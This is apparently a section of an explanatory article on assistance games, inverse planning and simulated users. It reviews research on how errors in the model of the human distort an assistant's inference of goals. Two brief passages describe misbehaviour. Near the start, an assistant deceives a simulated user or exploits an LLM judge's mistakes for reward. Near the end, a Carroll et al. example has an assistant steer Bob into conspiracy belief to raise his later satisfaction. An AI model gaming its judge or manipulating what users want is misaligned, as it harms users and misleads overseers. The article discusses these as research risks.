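Suppose the hidden task is to plan a three-day trip for someone who can't walk far, but the first message only asks for a three-day itinerary. Under ordinary training, an assistant that answers at once may get a high rating for a pleasant itinerary. In the game, it fails if the itinerary is full of long walks, so it has a reason to ask about the traveller's needs first. Over many rounds, it could learn which details people tend to leave out.

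The design should also reduce the incentive to deceive. If the assistant convinces the simulated user that a bad itinerary is suitable, the judge can still give a low reward because it has the original task. But the judge is a language model too, and an assistant might learn to exploit its mistakes. Laidlaw and colleagues' version for programming avoids part of this problem by using tests as the hidden goal. If the user can't see some of the tests, the assistant gains by looking for bugs that the user hasn't noticed.

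As outlined, the reward depends only on whether the assistant completes the task, so an unnecessary question doesn't lower it unless the simulated user loses patience and leaves. A small penalty for each message would discourage needless questions, much as the discount factor does in the original definition of an assistance game.

The proposal is an outline without an experiment. It would move goal inference into training, as AssistanceZero does, and the finished assistant would need neither Bayes' rule nor a planner. Cognitive models could still contribute to training. For instance, a planner could score the goals a language model proposes, as in *MindZero*. An assistance game for chat also needs a human model. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest prompting a language model to act as a person with a given task, perhaps after further training on real conversations. The assistant would then learn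 to help that simulated person, who may explain their wishes more clearly or patiently than real users do.

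## What happens when the model of the human is wrong?

Inverse planners and simulated users are built on assumptions about how people act on their goals. If those assumptions are wrong, an assistant can calculate correctly and still help with the wrong thing. More observations don't necessarily correct the error, because different combinations of goals and mistakes can produce the same behaviour.

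### Goals and mistakes can look the same

In the four-gem example, suppose the person walks straight to the red gem. Two explanations fit equally well:

- They want the red gem and choose the best action at every step.
- They want to avoid the red gem and choose the worst action at every step.

Both predict the same behaviour in every possible maze, so the assistant can't tell them apart by watching for longer. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour. For every reward function, some planner produces exactly the behaviour that the assistant has observed. So even if the assistant knows what the person would do in every situation, whatever it does might incur at least half of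 the greatest possible regret.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible explanation of someone's behaviour usually isn't the simplest one. Once a program can describe the behaviour, it needs very little extra code to say that the person wants to do whatever they are doing, or that they want nothing and act by reflex. Separating the behaviour into real goals and real biases takes more code. An explanation that reverses both the person's goals and how they pursue them is about as simple as the sensible one, since it only adds two minus signs.

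In practice, fairly modest assumptions about planning rule out most of these explanations. For example, Boltzmann rationality with β above zero excludes a person who always does the opposite of what they want. If that model is exactly right, complete knowledge of someone's behaviour even determines how they would rank all possible policies. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that such assumptions work, but argue that they have to come from somewhere other than the observations. They add that people often agree about who is being irrational, so people must already share some assumptions of this kind.

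### How much damage a small error can do

Nobody expects a human model to be exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly correct model leads to nearly correct inferences about the person's goals. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found that whether it does depends on the kind of error.

Hong and colleagues' negative result applies to continuous actions, such as joystick movements. For any set of observed movements, they construct a hypothetical person who differs from the assistant's model by as little as we like in every situation. Yet the assistant's estimate of what this person wants has a squared error of more than half the largest possible. The construction gives the person an unusual preference for exactly the positions the assistant observed, which they consider unlikely in practice.

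Their positive result assumes that the probability of each action responds smoothly to the reward. Roughly, if making a goal more valuable has made an action less attractive, making the goal more valuable still can't make the action attractive again. Then:

average squared error in the inferred reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence between the person and the model

Here c measures how sharply the action probabilities change with the reward. Halving the model's error halves this bound. The condition can fail even in simple navigation problems, but it seemed to hold for the biases that Hong and colleagues simulated, such as short-sightedness and overconfidence about the effects of one's actions.

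They also recorded ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways, so a program that assumed good piloting inferred the wrong landing spot. The error shrank steadily as the researchers made the assumed pilot more like a network trained to imitate these players. This is encouraging, although the unknown goal was a single number, the position of the landing pad.

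Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are much less optimistic than Hong and colleagues, and object to their measuring error by the distance between two sets of reward values. Doubling every reward can change the values a lot without changing what anyone should do. Reversing the signs of a set of very small rewards barely changes the values but makes the best policy the worst. Skalse and Abate instead compare how two reward functions rank policies. By that measure, even a tiny error in the assumed discount factor, or in the assumed effects of the person's actions, can lead to a reward function almost unrelated to the true one.

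Suppose someone is indifferent between a gem worth 10 now and a better one that takes 20 more steps to reach. If they discount rewards by 10% per step, the better gem must be worth about 82 to them. An assistant that assumes a 5% discount will infer a value of about 28.

If an assistant knows a Boltzmann-rational person's whole policy but has the wrong β, it still ranks the rewards correctly and only gets their scale wrong. This is because doubling β has the same effect on the person's behaviour as doubling all the rewards. But when the assistant has seen only one or two steps, as in the four-gem example, a wrong β can make it far too confident.

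The two papers reach different conclusions partly because Skalse and Abate require a guarantee that covers every possible reward function, including very strange ones. They note that a restricted set of reward functions might avoid the problem if it contains the true one, and a list of four gems is such a set. A short list of goals may therefore make inference less sensitive to errors in the model of the human, as well as faster. An assistant for open-ended goals would lose both advantages.

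Misidentifying the type of mistake a person makes may matter more than misjudging its size. *Human irrationality* (2021) found in simulations that treating every person as Boltzmann-rational impaired inference far more than the irrationality itself did. One simulated person looks at most four steps ahead, so they walk to a small reward nearby instead of a large one farther away. A program that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the large reward can't be worth much more to them than the small one.

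### When the assistant expects a teacher

Some assistants, such as the pragmatic robot of Fisac and colleagues, rely on the particularly strong assumption that people will signal their goals. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) examines what happens if this assumption is false.

In their example, a robot infers from a person's path whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is allowed, a person who is just walking uses the grass half the time, while a person who is teaching always uses it. Suppose the robot starts with even odds and the person stays on the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes the person is not teaching, now assigns probability 2/3 to the grass being forbidden. A pragmatic robot, which assumes the person is teaching, becomes certain that it is forbidden, and this certainty is unjustified if the person was just walking.

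Milli and Dragan proved that the four possible pairs always rank as follows, from best to worst, with ties allowed:

1. a teaching human and a pragmatic robot
2. a teaching human and a literal robot
3. a plain human and a literal robot
4. a plain human and a pragmatic robot

Each robot is by definition the best partner for the human it expects, which determines the order within the top two pairs and within the bottom two. Ranking the second pair above the third requires only the assumption that teaching a literal robot works at least as well as ignoring it. It is therefore safer for a robot to overlook a human's teaching than to assume the human is teaching when they are not.

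They then used the recordings of 60 people from the experiment by Ho and colleagues, in which each of three tile colours could be safe or dangerous. The robot had to pick the right one of the eight possible combinations. As the theory predicted, the pragmatic robot did worst with people who were only doing the task. But it also did slightly worse than the literal robot with people who were trying to teach. That difference was not statistically significant, but the theory had predicted a clear advantage for the pragmatic robot.

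One reason is that people who try to teach don't all do it the way the model assumes. The teaching model fit only 70% of them better than the plain model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But at 90% the pragmatic robot would still have been ahead, so the real people must also have differed from the model in ways that nobody identified.

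A half-and-half mixture of teaching and plain behaviour predicted these people's actions much better than either model alone, but a robot that used the mixture inferred their rewards no more accurately. Milli and Dragan prove with a small example that a model can be better at predicting actions but worse for inferring goals. In the example, the less accurate model happens to compensate for a wrong prior. With the right prior, the more accurate model would have done better, so the example also shows that errors in different parts of an assistant can interact.

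Lazarski and Fernández Fisac defend pragmatic robots on other grounds. In their building example, a literal robot with an initial belief of 0.2 in shape A always builds shape B, whatever the person does. We can work out how often each robot succeeds if one person in five does want A and nobody makes mistakes:

| How people who want B begin | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| On top or at the side, equally often | 80% | 60% |
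| Half of them always on top, the rest either way | 80% | 80% |
| Always on top | 80% | 100% |

In the first row, as in Milli and Dragan, the literal robot is better for people who don't signal. But it fails only people who want A, and they can do nothing about it. With the pragmatic robot, anyone who gets the wrong shape can learn to start on top next time. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac value this control for its own sake, even when the robot's assumptions are wrong. They have not tested whether real users would discover the signal.

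### Eight models of a Minecraft player

The most direct comparison of human models for an assistance game comes from Laidlaw and colleagues, who needed a simulated builder to train their Minecraft assistant. They recorded 18 building sessions by five people, half of them alone and half with an experienced player helping, and compared eight models of three kinds:

- Two models learned to earn as much reward as possible, one with PPO and one with AlphaZero.
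- Three networks learned to imitate the recordings of people alone, with help, or both.
- Three models used a method called piKL, which combines each imitation network with tree search. It looks for actions that earn reward but stay close to what a person would do.

For the last two kinds, the table shows the versions that used all the recordings. Cross-entropy measures how badly a model predicts people's next actions, so lower is better.

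| Model | Cross-entropy, person alone | Cross-entropy, person with help | House finished after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 96% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 97% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 1.99 | 17% | 71% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 2.20 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | – | 42% | 95% |

If the cross-entropies use natural logarithms, as is usual, the imitation model typically gave a person's next action a probability of about 15%, AlphaZero about 0.1%, and PPO about five in a million. A uniform guess over all 20,000 actions would give it 50 in a million, a cross-entropy of 9.9, so the PPO model was worse than guessing. Its policy had probably converged on one efficient way of building and gave almost no probability to anything else.

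The imitation model predicts single actions best but builds too slowly, because its small errors accumulate over a session. piKL adds planning, which corrects this but makes predictions slightly less accurate. Assistants trained with piKL builders also seemed to work best with the other simulated builders, so Laidlaw and colleagues chose piKL for the assistant they later tested with people.

These results count against the common assumption in cognitive models that people are Boltzmann-rational, meaning that they plan almost perfectly with some added noise. The PPO model roughly fits this assumption because it was rewarded for acting unpredictably, and noisy but near-perfect planning is clearly a poor description of someone building a house. But none of the eight models was a planner with a limited search budget, like the one Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use to explain detours and dead ends. The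 success of piKL suggests that a good model of a builder should include some planning. The comparison also measured how well each model predicts actions when given the goal, which Milli and Dragan's results show is an imperfect guide to how well it would infer the goal. Finally, five people are a very small sample of the ways people build.

### Simulated users in conversation

Newer evidence comes from chat assistants. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment much like the conversational assistance game that Laidlaw and colleagues proposed. They trained several copies of one small assistant in conversations with at most five messages from each side, changing only the simulated user from one copy to the next.

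One assistant was trained with a simulated user, a language model instructed to act like a person. Another was trained with the same model after it had been further trained on messages that real people had written to chatbots. In a study with 283 participants, people preferred the first assistant to the original assistant 51% of the time, which is no better than chance, and preferred the second to the original 58% of the time. The role-playing model had been too predictable and cooperative, and what the first assistant learned from it didn't carry over to people.

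On a benchmark of real requests, building the fine-tuned simulated user on a larger language model made it more useful for training, but a larger model did not clearly help the role-playing one. Realism mattered most in open-ended tasks such as creative writing and made no significant difference in mathematics and programming, where the right answer depends less on the user.

In both Minecraft and conversation, models fitted to recordings of people worked better than models built only on assumptions about them. But according to *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), fitted models are harder to adapt to new kinds of user or to a different assistant. Inverse planning is strongest in new situations, because a planner can predict behaviour in a building that nobody has visited.

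### Possible remedies

The easiest precaution is to treat β as unknown, as CLIPS does. In the four-gem example, an assistant that is sure that β = 3 almost rules out the blue gem after one mistaken step left. If it considers β = 0.25 and β = 3 equally likely, the probability it assigns to blue falls only from 0.25 to about 0.10, and a few steps in the other direction can restore it. Treating β as unknown protects against random slips of unknown frequency, but it doesn't help much with someone who is short-sighted or misinformed, because their mistakes are all biased the same way.

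An assistant can also allow for several types of people. Ho and Griffiths describe research on more than 10,000 choices between gambles, in which a mixture of classic theories predicted people as well as an unconstrained neural network while needing far less data. *SimulatorArena* (2025) reports that adding user profiles to simulated chat users brought their ratings of assistants closer to real people's, with a correlation above 0.7. Both findings are only about prediction, though, and Milli and Dragan's mixture also predicted people better without improving the robot's inferences.

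A more ambitious approach is to keep the cognitive model but learn its settings from behaviour. In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023), Jacob, Gupta and Andreas estimate both how far ahead each person plans and what they want. The program has to consider every possible depth of planning, but it can do this with one search, because a search to depth 20 also produces the predictions for depths 1 to 19 on the way.

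Suppose someone prefers an orange star to a blue one but goes to the blue one whenever the route to the orange one is complicated. If the simple and complicated routes to the orange star are equally long, a Boltzmann model can't explain this behavior, because it ignores how hard a route is to find. A model with a planning limit can explain it, and an assistant that used such a model would have reason to offer a hint.

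In a test with simulated people who planned between 1 and 20 steps ahead, this method predicted 44% of their next moves in a maze, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model. These were ideal conditions, because the simulated people planned exactly as the method assumes. With real data from chess games and a game about describing colours, it did at least as well as Boltzmann models, and its estimates of players' limits were related to their skill. It seems the most promising remedy for inverse planning, although no one has tested it in an assistant.

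### Goals that change or don't exist yet

A standard assistance game has one goal, fixed from the start. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes a user, Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to order fast food. She may have changed her mind, or this may be the lapse she wanted to guard against. Her behaviour fits both explanations, so even a good model of human planning may not settle what the assistant should do.

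The problem gets worse if the assistant can influence what people want. In another of their examples, an assistant can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want to see them. The first one is worth −100 to him, but it turns him into a believer, and each one after that is worth +100. An assistant that adds up Bob's satisfaction at each moment will convert him if it looks more than two steps ahead. Judging everything by Bob's original wishes avoids this, but the same rule would hold people to unhealthy views they would otherwise have outgrown. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining the assistant's objective. Each either rewarded some undesirable influence or was so cautious that the assistant often did nothing.

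Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give algorithms that allow the goal to change in every round, but the guarantees require the whole sequence of goals to be fixed before the game begins. They prove that an assistant faces fundamental limits on what it can learn if the goals can depend on what has happened so far, as Bob's do.

Sometimes the person has no definite goal yet. The users in the Minecraft study had a blueprint, and the simulated chat users of Suh and colleagues had an aim from their first message. But a language model had extracted the chat users' aims from complete conversations between real people and chatbots, so some may be aims that the person only arrived at along the way. Similarly, if someone is just looking around, an inverse planner without "undecided" among its hypotheses will treat their wandering as an inefficient route to one of the goals it does consider. It may then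 start helping with that goal, for example by fetching the key.
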